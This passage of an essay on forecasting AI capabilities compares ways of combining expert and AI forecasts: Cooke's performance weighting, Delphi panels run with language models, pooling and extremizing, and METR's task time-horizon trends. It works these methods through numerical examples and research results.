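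However, the test is crude with ten questions. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, point out that nobody can score above 0.83, because an answer can't be split between bins. In one of their examples, an expert scores 0.39 instead of 0.83 only because four of his middle numbers were exactly right, and the formula puts an answer equal to the middle number in the bin below it. They advise against reading much into differences of this size, but the weights depend on them.

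### Information, the cut-off and the weights

An expert can do fairly well on accuracy by giving enormous ranges. If all ten answers fall inside her range, five on each side of her middle number, she scores 0.55. The analyst therefore also calculates an information score, which rewards experts for concentrating their probability. For each question, he sets an overall range, usually the smallest one that contains every expert's numbers and the true answer, plus 10% at each end. For a test score he can simply use 0 to 100. If bin k takes up a share uₖ of that range, the information score is

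I = Σ πₖ ln(πₖ/uₖ),

averaged over the questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who says 30, 50 and 70 gets 0.55, and one who says 40, 50 and 60 gets about 1.15.

An expert's weight is proportional to C × I if C is at least the cut-off α, and zero otherwise. Suppose Dan's ranges are like the wider one and Eva's are like the narrower one. A third expert, Finn, gives ranges as narrow as Eva's but has a better record.

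| Expert | Answers in each bin | Accuracy, C | Information, I | C × I | Weight without a cut-off | Weight with a cut-off of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dan | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.376 | 51.0% | 51.1% |
| Finn | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0.31 | 1.15 | 0.359 | 48.7% | 48.9% |
| Eva | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 1.15 | 0.002 | 0.3% | 0 |

Narrow ranges bring Finn almost level with Dan, but they can't do the same for Eva. She would need an information score of about 200 to match Dan, and Cooke notes that information scores within a panel usually differ by less than a factor of three.

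Cooke's method puts accuracy ahead of informativeness. Among our imaginary forecasters, it would favor Ada, who always stated the base rate, over Cleo, who was always twenty points too high but had a better Brier score. Cleo would be the better guide if her error were corrected, but ten seed questions are rather few for estimating a correction. Someone who plans to take the expert at face value has good reason to put accuracy first.

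The analyst can fix the cut-off at 0.05 or 0.01, or set it so low that every expert counts. He can also optimise it by trying each expert's accuracy score as the cut-off and combining the experts who pass. He then scores each combination on the seed questions, as if it were another expert, and keeps the one with the highest product of accuracy and information. This often leaves very few experts. In 15 of Colson and Cooke's 33 panels, a single expert ended up with all the weight.

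Cooke uses a cut-off mainly to encourage honesty, because with it an expert gets the best score in the long run only by stating her real beliefs. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) cites critics who object that the accuracy score is not a proper scoring rule and that the weights change with the choice of seed questions. Cooke's guarantee does depend on a long run, which ten questions do not provide.

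In the last step, the analyst averages the experts' distributions using the weights:

F(x) = Σ wₑFₑ(x),

where Fₑ(x) is the probability that expert e gives to an answer no higher than x. Suppose a laboratory would treat a score above 70 on some test next year as a sign of a dangerous capability. Dan says 30, 50 and 70, so he gives this a 5% chance. Finn says 60, 70 and 80, which makes it 50%. Eva says 10, 20 and 30, which leaves about 2%. The weighted combination gives 27%, while a plain average of the three gives 19%. If the laboratory's threshold for buying a safeguard is 20%, as in our earlier example, the weights decide whether it buys.

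### Testing the weights on new questions

Performance weights often make the combined forecast much narrower. In an article for the magazine Resources, Cooke describes 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. Equal weights gave a combined median of 286 and a 90% range of 1 to 4,769. Performance weights gave a median of 230 and a 90% range of 60 to 350. Cooke picked this question because it illustrates the point well, so it is weaker evidence than the overall record.

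Performance weights had a higher product of accuracy and information than equal weights in 53 of the 58 panels in Cooke's 2022 tally. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) criticizes an earlier comparison, in which Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 cases. The researchers had judged the weights by the formula that produced them, and on the same seed questions. The objection applies equally to the tally of 58.

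Cross-validation answers half of the objection. The analyst calculates the weights from some of the seed questions and tests the combined forecast on the rest. On a summary measure that Colson and Cooke had developed earlier, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of 33 panels. If the two methods were equally good and the panels independent, performance weights would win at least 26 panels about once in 1,500 tries.

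Researchers have argued over how to split the questions between setting the weights and testing them. Some removed one question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. Cooke objects that this is biased against performance weights, because removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight just before the test on that question. Splitting the questions more evenly avoids some of that bias but leaves few questions for scoring experts or comparing ways of combining their judgments.

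A deeper problem is that the test questions are still seed questions. The model assumes that experts who do well on seeds will also do well on targets, but people seldom learn the answers to the targets. Colson and Cooke report that researchers later observed those answers in only two of the 45 oldest studies and none of the 33 newer ones.

Opponents also doubt that lasting differences between experts are large enough to measure, as Hanea, Burgman and colleagues note in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*. Cooke and two colleagues tested this on 49 panels. For each panel, they randomly reassigned the answers to each question among the experts, which removed any real differences in skill, and repeated this 1,000 times. If skill made no difference, the best real expert should have beaten at least 70% of the best shuffled experts in about 15 panels,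 but this happened in 31. The experts evidently did differ in skill, at least on seed questions.

How much performance weights help is less clear. Williams and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, cite several studies in which equal weights did about as well as the alternatives or only slightly worse. Calleo's simulations suggest that the cut-off partly explains this. He simulated panels that mixed good and bad experts, weighted them on twenty seed questions and tested the results on forty new ones with a proper scoring rule. Without a cut-off, performance weights reduced the average penalty by 14% to 19% compared with equal weights. With the optimised cut-off, the reduction was never more than about 6%, and in one case the penalty rose slightly. An analyst who uses performance weights would probably do better to keep more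 of the panel.

### Seed questions about AI

Hanea and Nane prefer seed questions that ask experts to predict something in the same field and format as the targets. For AI, these could be questions about results due to be published within weeks, such as a new model's score on a test or the length of software task it can complete half the time. Laboratories and government institutes that test unreleased models also have results that outside experts have not seen. Older public results are less suitable because specialists may remember them, in which case the question tests memory instead of judgement.

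An analyst can also score experts on past changes in the quantity they will forecast. *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019) scored experts on past changes in food prices before using their forecasts of future changes. For AI, an analyst could ask how much the best score on a little-known test rose over a given six months.

Seed questions about AI quickly go out of date. For example, a question about the best score on FrontierMath was hard until OpenAI announced o3, and then anyone who followed the news could answer it easily. The analyst can write new questions, but the experts' old scores may also go out of date, because someone who judged progress well under one way of building models may judge it badly under the next. The Great Lakes researchers could wait for annual reports, but an AI panel would probably need new seed questions and new weights every few months.

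A seed question that resolves next month also differs greatly from a target question ten years off. Hanea and Nane see no reason to assume that skill at one kind of task carries over to another. They cite two studies in which experts who were good at stating ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at judging how quantities depend on each other. An expert with an excellent record of forecasting test scores a month ahead may have no special insight into when AI systems will be able to run a laboratory.

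The format also restricts the choice of questions, because the classical model works best for quantities on a continuous scale, such as test scores, costs and dates. Hanea and Nane note that a version for yes-or-no events exists, but it needs many more seeds and analysts have rarely used it. A laboratory that wants the probability of crossing some threshold should therefore ask for a distribution over scores, as in the example with Dan, Finn and Eva, and calculate the probability from that.

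Ten seed questions about AI may also carry less information than ten independent ones. The accuracy score treats the answers as independent, but a single new training method could raise AI results on every test at once and push all of the answers into the same bin. In Calleo's worst simulated case, a hundred seeds with a common cause carried about as much information as 13 independent ones, and 68% of perfectly calibrated experts scored below 0.05, when only 5% should have. In three real panels, on political violence, terrorism and oil markets, he estimated that 18 to 21 seeds carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

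His simplest correction replaces N in the formula for T with the effective number of seeds. If Eva's ten seeds counted as only five independent ones, her accuracy score would rise from 0.002 to 0.057, just above the usual cut-off. Without a cut-off, her weight would rise from 0.3% to about 5%. Adding questions can't always solve the problem, because if the surprises on every pair of questions have a correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number of seeds counts as no more than about 15 independent ones. The correction makes the scores better reflect how much evidence the seeds provide, but it didn't improve the combined forecasts in Calleo's simulations and sometimes made them slightly worse.

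### Errors that all the experts share

A weighted average can never be higher than the highest forecast or lower than the lowest. If one expert says 8% and another says 20%, as the two groups in METR's pilot did, weighting can produce any figure from 8% to 20%, but not 30%. If the true probability is 30%, giving all the weight to the second expert still leaves the forecast ten percentage points too low.

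Suppose AI progresses faster than a whole panel expects. The true answers to ten questions fall 0, 2, 3 and 5 in one expert's four bins, and 0, 3, 4 and 3 in another's. Their accuracy scores are 0.0006 and 0.06, so if their ranges are equally narrow, the second expert gets about a hundred times the weight of the first. The combined forecast is almost exactly the second expert's. But his forecasts are too low as well, since three of the ten answers were above values he gave only a 5% chance of being exceeded.

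The seed questions can reveal the problem, because the analyst scores the combined distribution too. Correcting it is harder, because the classical model has no step for shifting everyone's forecasts upwards. The regression with a constant, which corrected Cleo's twenty-point error, does this, but it relies on the error staying the same. Seeds that resolve next month also may not reveal an error about the next decade. For example, a panel's members could be right about every test this spring and still all be wrong in the same direction about whether progress will speed up.

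Weighting experts by their scores can make the combined forecast worse when every expert scores badly. On the panel about political violence, all 15 experts who answered every seed had accuracy scores below 0.001, and the optimised weights gave one of them 98% of the weight. In Cooke's own tally, equal weights scored 0.44 for accuracy on that panel and performance weights scored 0.13. Equal weights probably did better because the experts were overconfident in different places, so averaging all of them produced suitably wide ranges. Hanea and Nane conclude that equal weights are the better choice when the whole panel is poorly calibrated.

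### Delphi panels, with people and with language models

Weighting can only combine the opinions that experts already hold, whereas discussion may change them. The best-known structured form of discussion is the Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s. Experts first give estimates and reasons separately. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary, the experts revise their estimates, and the cycle repeats until the estimates settle. A good argument can move the panel's estimates outside their original range, which weighting cannot do.

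Hanea and colleagues report, however, that Delphi panels often converge without becoming more accurate, and that sharing the reasons behind the estimates seems to be important for improvement. In their own protocol, IDEA, experts question one another openly between rounds, then make their final estimates in private so that nobody has to defer to the most forceful speaker. An analyst can combine those estimates using Cooke's weights, so a panel can use both discussion and scoring.

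Researchers have begun to use such methods for AI risk. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) describes a study in which Malcolm Murray and colleagues (2025) asked two panels of cybersecurity experts for the chance that an attacker would succeed in developing malware with a language model's help. The experts were told the hardest task the model could solve in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, as a measure of its capability. The chance without a model was 25%. Both panels gave higher estimates for more capable models, but their estimates differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. Steve Barrett and colleagues (2025) extended the approach to ten quantities in a ransomware attack, including the number of attackers and the size of the ransom. Both studies used two rounds.

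A Delphi study with three rounds usually takes three or four months, which is a long time in AI, so Lorenz and Fritz replaced the people with language models. They gave each of five copies of a model a different role, such as malware analyst or intelligence officer, and had another copy act as the facilitator. Because nobody can observe the true risk of an attack, they first tested the method on an observable quantity, how often AI agents succeed at three sets of security tasks. They hid one result at a time and asked the panel to estimate it from the others, so the hidden results worked much like seed questions.

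Panels with GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 in all five roles had an average error between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, while guessing the average of the other agents gave errors of 12 to 20 points. Most of the panels' skill came from information about which agents were involved. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the names of the agents and the tests, the correlation between the panels' estimates and the results on Cybench fell from 0.97 to −0.22.

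The panels succeeded mostly at filling gaps between known results. On CyberGym, the largest of the three sets, their biggest misses came when the hidden agent was better than every agent they had seen, which is the kind of agent a capability forecast usually concerns. Their ranges were also much weaker than their point estimates, containing the true result in only 39% to 80% of cases. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating the ranges as confidence intervals. To apply Cooke's test, an analyst would have to ask the models for ranges with stated probabilities, and these results suggest that many of those ranges would be too narrow.

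Lorenz and Fritz then repeated the human studies. On Murray's questions, the GPT-5.1 panel differed from one human panel by 5 points on average, much less than the two human panels differed from each other. The Opus 4.1 panel gave higher estimates and differed from the same human panel by almost 13 points. On Barrett's question about ransoms, both model panels' estimates were far too low. Their written reasoning showed that most panelists had multiplied the typical ransom by the share of victims who pay, although the question concerned only victims who do pay. Lorenz and Fritz reworded the ambiguous question and ran it again, which would have been much harder with a human panel, and GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median.

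Agreement with people is weaker evidence than agreement with results, because the people may be wrong too. Five roles played by one model are also not independent experts. On Barrett's questions, different roles on the same model differed by only 2.4 points in their first estimates and by 0.5 after discussion. The same role on different models differed by 4.8 points, and discussion barely reduced that. The roles on a single-model panel therefore share most of that model's errors, and weighting them by their scores would do little to correct those errors.

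Weighting different models is more promising. In *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, Zheng and Zhang (2026) had a panel of seven language models answer exam questions, and set aside a fifth of the questions as seeds. They applied Cooke's idea with a different formula, giving each model a weight that rose with its average log score on seeds from the same subject. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the weighted panel got 87.8% right and the equally weighted panel 83.8%. The best single model got 88.0%, so on this test the weights mainly kept the weaker models from lowering the panel's accuracy.

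Exam questions already have answers, and a model that knows many of them is not necessarily good at forecasting what its successors will do. Neither Zheng and Zhang nor Lorenz and Fritz ran the full classical model on forecasts of AI capability. Superforecasters are chosen for AI panels because of their earlier scores, which is a rough form of weighting, but they earned those scores mostly on questions about other subjects. For now, the case for weighting AI forecasters by their scores depends largely on results from panels about fish, volcanoes and food.

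## The view that many forecasts should be pooled with little weighting

Someone who doubts that skill at seed questions carries over to AI can skip the test and weight every forecaster equally. People who favour this approach look for a large and varied group, and they don't need track records or have to decide which expert to believe. An algebraic argument also supports the approach.

Suppose two experts give an event chances of 10% and 40%, and it happens. Their Brier penalties are 0.81 and 0.36, which average 0.585. The average forecast, 25%, has a penalty of 0.5625. If the event doesn't happen, the experts' penalties average 0.085, and the penalty on 25% is 0.0625. The average forecast does better by 0.0225 in both cases, which equals the spread of the forecasts, meaning their average squared distance from their mean. Each forecast is 0.15 from the mean, and 0.15² is 0.0225.

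For n forecasts qᵢ with mean q̄, the general identity is

(q̄ − y)² = (1/n) Σ (qᵢ − y)² − (1/n) Σ (qᵢ − q̄)².

It can be proved by writing qᵢ − y as (qᵢ − q̄) + (q̄ − y), squaring it and averaging over the forecasters. The cross term vanishes because the differences between the forecasts and their mean add up to zero. The proof works for any value of y, so the true probability r can take its place. Unless all the forecasts are identical, the squared distance between their mean and r is therefore smaller than the average squared distance between each forecast and r.

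That comparison is with an expert picked at random. The expert who said 40% had a penalty of 0.36, so anyone who could have identified her in advance should have used her forecast instead of the average. The average can also be far from the truth. If the true probability was 60%, the average forecast of 25% was 35 points too low, and averaging reduced the expected squared distance from the truth only from 0.145 to 0.1225.

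The identity also does not guarantee that pooling helps a decision-maker with one particular threshold. If the true probability is 15%, the forecast of 25% leads the laboratory with the 20% threshold to buy its safeguard and lose 0.05 on average. If it had followed one of the two experts, chosen at random, it would have bought the safeguard only half the time and lost 0.025 on average.

Pooling forecasts helps less when the forecasters make the same mistakes. Suppose every forecast has a shared error of 10 percentage points, plus an independent error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 15 points. The average of n forecasts then has an expected squared error of 0.01 + 0.0225/n. That is 0.0325 for one forecast, 0.0145 for five and 0.0123 for ten, and adding more can't bring it below 0.01. Shared errors about AI can be large. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the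 median forecasts of AI progress were mostly too low.

### Means, medians and odds

The arithmetic mean, or linear pool, is only one way to combine probabilities. The logarithmic pool averages the forecasters' log-odds, which is the same as taking the geometric mean of their odds. Forecasts of 10% and 40% correspond to odds of 1/9 and 2/3. The square root of their product is 0.272, which converts to a probability of about 21%. The median pool takes the middle forecast, or the midpoint of the middle two.

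Neyman and Roughgarden give the example of three weather models that put the chance of a hurricane hitting Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%. The other rows below use invented forecasts.

| Forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 40% | 25% | 21% | 25% |
| 0.1%, 40% | 20% | 2.5% | 20% |
| 10%, 25%, 70% | 35% | 31% | 25% |
| 10%, 25%, 95% | 43% | 47% | 25% |

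The median stays at 25% when the highest forecast rises from 70% to 95%. This helps if the third forecaster is careless, but it discards information if she knows something the others don't. The logarithmic pool is very sensitive to forecasts near 0 or 1. One expert's forecast of 0.1% lowers it to 2.5%, and a forecast of zero would make it zero regardless of the other forecasts.

Neyman and Roughgarden choose between pools by asking how the decision-maker would score a forecast. Using Savage's curve G for that scoring rule, they take as the pool the forecast q* at which the curve's slope equals the weighted average of its slopes at the experts' forecasts:

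G′(q*) = Σ wᵢ G′(qᵢ).

For the Brier score, G(x) is x² and the slope is 2x, so averaging slopes means averaging probabilities. For the log score, the slope at x is ln(x/(1 − x)), so averaging slopes means averaging log-odds.

We can also find the pool by drawing the tangent to the curve at each expert's forecast, averaging these lines and raising the average line until it touches the curve. With G(x) = x² and forecasts of 0.1 and 0.4, the average line is 0.5x − 0.085. It touches the curve at 0.25 after rising by 0.0225, the gain we found before. Neyman and Roughgarden prove that the matching pool beats the experts' average score by the same amount whatever the outcome, and that no other forecast guarantees as large a gain.

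Under the log score, the logarithmic pool of 21% beats the experts' average score by 0.067 whether or not the event happens. The arithmetic mean of 25% beats it by 0.223 if the event happens but by only 0.020 if it doesn't. A pool that doesn't match the scoring rule can do worse than an expert picked at random. For example, under the Brier score, the logarithmic pool's penalty is 0.618 if the event happens, while the experts' average penalty is 0.585. A decision-maker who might have any threshold from 0 to 1 therefore has a reason to average probabilities, while one whose decisions mostly depend on very small risks has a reason to average log-odds.

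### Extremizing

These pools all stay within the range of the forecasts. Extremizing removes that limit by pushing the pooled forecast away from 50%, usually by multiplying the average log-odds by a number d greater than 1. Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025), in *AIA Forecaster*, a report on a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, set d to √3, or about 1.73. For forecasts of 10% and 40%, this moves the pool from 21% to 9.5%, below both forecasts.

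Going beyond both experts makes sense if they hold different evidence. Suppose one expert has tested a laboratory's current model and another has seen its training plans. Each has moved away from a common starting belief for a different reason, so a person with both reasons should move further than either. Guo, Li and Mu (2026), in *Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts*, give the exact formula for experts whose evidence is independent once we know whether the event happens. If O₀ is the odds they all started from and O₁ to Oₙ are their odds now, then

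combined odds = (O₁ × O₂ × … × Oₙ) / O₀ⁿ⁻¹.

The division is there because each expert's odds already include the starting belief, which should count only once. For experts who now say 10% and 40%, the answer depends heavily on where they began:

| Starting belief | Combined belief |
|---|---|
| 5% | 58% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 7% |

Independent evidence moves the combined belief away from the starting belief, whereas extremizing moves it away from 50%. The results are similar enough when the starting belief was about 50%. But if everyone started at 5%, both experts have found reasons for concern, and the right belief is 58%. Extremizing would give the laboratory a belief of 9.5%, below its threshold of 20%. This is a reason to be wary of the standard formula when forecasting a dangerous capability that seemed unlikely at the outset.

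Extremizing also does harm when the experts share their evidence. If two experts have read the same test results and both conclude that the danger is 30% likely, the second opinion adds no information, so the belief should stay at 30%. Multiplying the log-odds by √3 lowers it to 19%, and the laboratory forgoes a safeguard that was worth buying. The harm is greater if the experts also share a bias. If both say 30% only because they expect a slowdown in AI progress that won't happen, and the true probability is 60%, extremizing increases the error from 30 points to 41.

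Extremizing does directly correct a shared bias towards 50%. Alur and colleagues found that language models give probabilities too close to 50%, such as 60% when something like 85% would be right. On ForecastBench, a set of forecasting questions maintained by the Forecasting Research Institute, the mean of ten forecasts from their system had a Brier score of 0.1140. Extremizing the average log-odds improved the score to 0.1085, and applying the same correction to the arithmetic mean improved it to 0.1076. The ten forecasts came from copies of one system that could search the same news, so the improvement probably came more from correcting this bias than from combining independent evidence.

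### What follows from calibration alone

A decision-maker usually can't tell how much evidence her experts share. Guo and colleagues ask how far she can get if she knows only that each expert is calibrated. In their simplest example, two experts forecast rain over a long period that divides into three equal parts:

| Days | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Average forecast | How often it rains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
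| First third | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Middle third | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | never |
| Last third | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

If both experts are calibrated, the decision-maker can work out the last column without seeing the weather. Expert 2 says 2/3 only in the first third, so it must rain on two-thirds of those days. Expert 1 says 1/3 in the first and middle thirds, so it must rain on one-third of those days taken together. The first third already accounts for all of that rain, so it never rains in the middle third. Expert 1 says 2/3 only in the last third, so it must rain on two-thirds of those days too.

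When the experts disagree, the higher forecast is right, and when both forecast a 1/3 chance of rain, it never rains. If the decision-maker should prepare whenever rain is more than 50% likely, she should prepare in the first and last thirds. She can't work this out from either expert alone, because each gives the same forecast for the dry days as for one of the wet periods.

Averaging recovers only a little of this information. Each expert has a Brier score of 0.222, their average forecast has 0.204 and the correct combined belief has 0.148, so averaging achieves a quarter of the possible improvement. The average is also miscalibrated, since it rains on two-thirds of the days when the average forecast is 50%. Guo and colleagues cite a 2010 paper in which Ranjan and Gneiting showed that this is a general problem with averaging calibrated forecasts.

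The rain example works out neatly because each expert sometimes gives a forecast that picks out a single block of days. More often, calibration only narrows the possibilities. In another of Guo and colleagues' examples, one expert always says 1/3 or 2/3 and the other always says 1/6 or 3/4. The proportions are easiest to follow over 42 days. The first expert says 1/3 on 21 of them, so the event happens on 7 of those, and the same reasoning gives a total for each of the other three forecasts. If x is the number of events on the days when the forecasts are 1/3 and 1/6, these totals determine everything else:

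| Forecasts | Days | Events | Possible frequency | Frequency if evidence is independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 and 1/6 | 11 | x | 0% to 27% | 9% |
| 1/3 and 3/4 | 10 | 7 − x | 40% to 70% | 60% |
| 2/3 and 1/6 | 7 | 3 − x | 0% to 43% | 29% |
| 2/3 and 3/4 | 14 | 11 + x | 79% to 100% | 86% |

No row can have a negative number of events, so x can be anything from 0 to 3. Given the payoffs in this example, acting is worthwhile when the event is more than 25% likely. In two rows, the decision-maker can't tell whether the probability is above that threshold. Guo and colleagues recommend the rule with the best guaranteed payoff, which is 69 points over the 42 days. Someone who knew that the evidence was independent would expect 70. The decision-maker can also guarantee 69 points by following only the second expert, so pooling with calibration alone gives her no advantage here over following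 the better expert.

Other researchers have tried to combine calibrated experts' forecasts into a new forecast that is also calibrated, so that people can use it whatever their threshold. Tang and Zhang (2026), in *Algorithmic Expert Aggregation*, imagine three equally common situations. One expert says 30% in the first two and 70% in the third, while another says 10% in the first and 60% in the other two. Together, these forecasts imply 10%, 50% and 70%, whereas plain averaging would give 20%, 45% and 65%. Tang and Zhang assume that the analyst knows what each expert says in each situation and how common the situations are, which they suggest a hospital could learn from years of patient records.

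Forecasts of AI capability offer nothing comparable. Few experts have given the same probability often enough for anyone to check their calibration, let alone count how often each pair of forecasts occurs. The results are a good reason to doubt that averaging is the best way to use a panel, but a laboratory can seldom learn from them what to do instead.

### Pooling everyone or pooling the best

Evidence that simple pooling works in practice increasingly comes from AI forecasters, because researchers can run them many times on the same question. On ForecastBench, a single forecast from Alur and colleagues' system had a Brier score of 0.1182 (lower is better), while the mean of ten forecasts scored 0.1140 and the median 0.1138. On a larger set of questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events, most of the improvement came from the first five forecasts.

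More elaborate methods did not always beat the mean. When Alur and colleagues had a language model pick the best of the ten forecasts, it scored 0.1191, no better than using one forecast. A model that wrote its own forecast after reading the ten scored 0.1168. Only a version that gathered new evidence, by searching for facts to settle the disagreements, beat the mean, with a score of 0.1125.

A less accurate forecaster can still improve a pool. On the prediction-market questions, the system scored 0.126 and the market prices scored 0.111 (lower is better), but a mixture with about two-thirds of the weight on the prices scored 0.106. If two forecasters are right on average and their errors are uncorrelated, weighting them equally beats using the better one alone as long as the worse one's average squared error is less than three times the better one's. If their errors have a correlation of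 0.5, the limit falls to about 1.7 times.

A large open contest attracts many forecasters who are beyond that limit. In FutureEval, a series run by the forecasting platform Metaculus, AI systems, or bots, compete with each other and with a team of ten professional forecasters. Metaculus picks the ten best bots by their results on questions that the professionals don't answer, then pools their forecasts with equal weight, using the median for yes-or-no questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that this team scored −0.26 against the professionals, a difference well within the range of chance. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08.

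If a yes-or-no question resolves yes, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability to the professionals' probability. An average of −0.26 therefore means that the ten bots typically gave what happened a probability about 0.3% lower, in relative terms, than the professionals did. For all 274 bots, it was about 11% lower.

The spring contest showed the same pattern in more detail. In *FutureEval spring results*, Metaculus reports that the best bot alone scored −4.51 and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Larger teams did worse, until the decline levelled off at about 50 bots. Metaculus attributes the decline to the lower skill of the bots further down the ranking. Shared errors may also have contributed, because a large group of bots that err in the same direction can shift the median much more than a few wild forecasts can. More than a third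 of the bots were Metaculus's own and used much the same prompt with different models.

These results support a compromise between this view and the view that experts should be scored first. Metaculus uses scores to decide who joins the team, but not to weight its members. The spring results showed no clear difference between teams of two and teams of ten, so a decision-maker who knows roughly which forecasters are good may not need to rank them precisely.

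But most of FutureEval's questions are not about AI capability. The spring questions covered 17 categories, including elections, sport and cryptocurrencies, and typical ones were about how many vehicles Tesla would deliver or what petrol would cost in April. They all resolved within a few months, so, like seed questions, they may be little evidence of who can forecast AI a decade ahead.

ForecastBench has a similar limitation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares AI systems with the median superforecaster forecast. The institute last collected those human forecasts in 2024 and has extrapolated from them since. A commenter on the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* objected that an earlier comparison was between a single model's forecast and the median of a crowd, which gave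 the humans the benefit of pooling.

Some of the AI systems may have had the same benefit indirectly. A market price is a kind of pooled forecast in which people who bet more have more influence, and ForecastBench shows forecasters the price on some questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, complains in *Not So Fast* that nobody has examined whether the top systems do more than combine such prices. According to *The copier line*, 442 of the 527 forecasters on the benchmark scored worse than the price they had seen, and none demonstrably beat it.

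AI systems competing against people also took first, second and fifth place in the September 2026 Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest with hundreds of entrants. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the best systems use extra techniques, such as having models from different companies research parts of a question and debate the answer. By the averaging identity, the variety that comes from mixing models helps a pooled forecast.

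A laboratory could now afford to pool dozens of such forecasts on every capability it worries about. Many of its questions would be conditional, such as how likely a dangerous capability is to appear if the laboratory trains a model with ten times the computing power. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes a test by the Forecasting Research Institute, around November 2025, in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. They have probably improved since, but if they all misunderstand a conditional question in the same way, pooling more of their forecasts won't correct the error.

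## The view that measured trends are a better guide than judgement

Weighting or pooling experts' forecasts does not correct a mistaken idea about AI that the experts share. A decision-maker can rely less on their opinions by plotting measured results against time, fitting a curve and extending it. Anyone with the data can repeat the calculation and check the curve against each new model. Simple trend rules have beaten individual forecasters in a tournament. Sarma and colleagues, who are wary of AGI forecasts, accept that trends in computing power have predictive value because they follow from the economics of hardware.

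Trends on any single test are hard to extrapolate because models soon get nearly everything right. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that nobody can extrapolate scores on a test hard enough for future models before someone has written it. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues at METR proposed a way round this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They put tasks of very different difficulty on one scale, the time a skilled human takes to do them. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time. The researchers combined three sets of tasks, ranging from single steps that take a few seconds to research problems that can occupy an expert for eight hours.

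### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks and times them. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, explain that about four people typically attempt each task, and the task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid timings, often because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's estimate. An AI model attempts each task about six times, and a program checks the results.

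METR next fits a curve to each model's successes and failures:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t,

where p is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a human t minutes. A more capable model has a higher α, and β is how much its log-odds fall each time the task doubles in length. The chance is 50% when log₂ t = α/β, which gives the time horizon. Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour and a β of 0.6. Doubling the length of a task multiplies its odds of success by 0.55, so it completes a two-hour task about 35% of the time. Its 80% horizon is only 12 minutes.

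The 50% chance here describes tasks of that length as a group, and the chance of success on any one of them may be much higher or lower. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks lasting between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third.

The last step is to plot the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fit a straight line. If the horizon starts at H₀ and doubles every d months, then after m months it is

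H = H₀ × 2^(m/d).

Nguyen and Fithian note that release dates aren't used to estimate the horizons, so the exponential growth isn't built into the method. METR also fitted other curves to the horizons of models released from 2019 to March 2025. The exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity on a definite date. METR rejected an S-shaped curve because it had seen no slowdown, and without one, small changes in the data greatly change the curve's estimated ceiling.

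### Where the uncertainty enters

Errors in the human times affect the horizons much more than the doubling time. If every task takes people half as long as METR thinks, every horizon halves, but the slope of the line on the logarithmic plot stays the same. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data in several ways, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. However, a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could also bias the slope.

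The estimates are least reliable for the most capable models, because few tasks are hard enough to test them. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon had an uncertainty interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR (2026) had already increased the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 that January, removed some flawed tasks and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Its November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, so the newest horizons and the original ones come from different tests.

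Increasing the horizon by the same factor also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Choosing between trends

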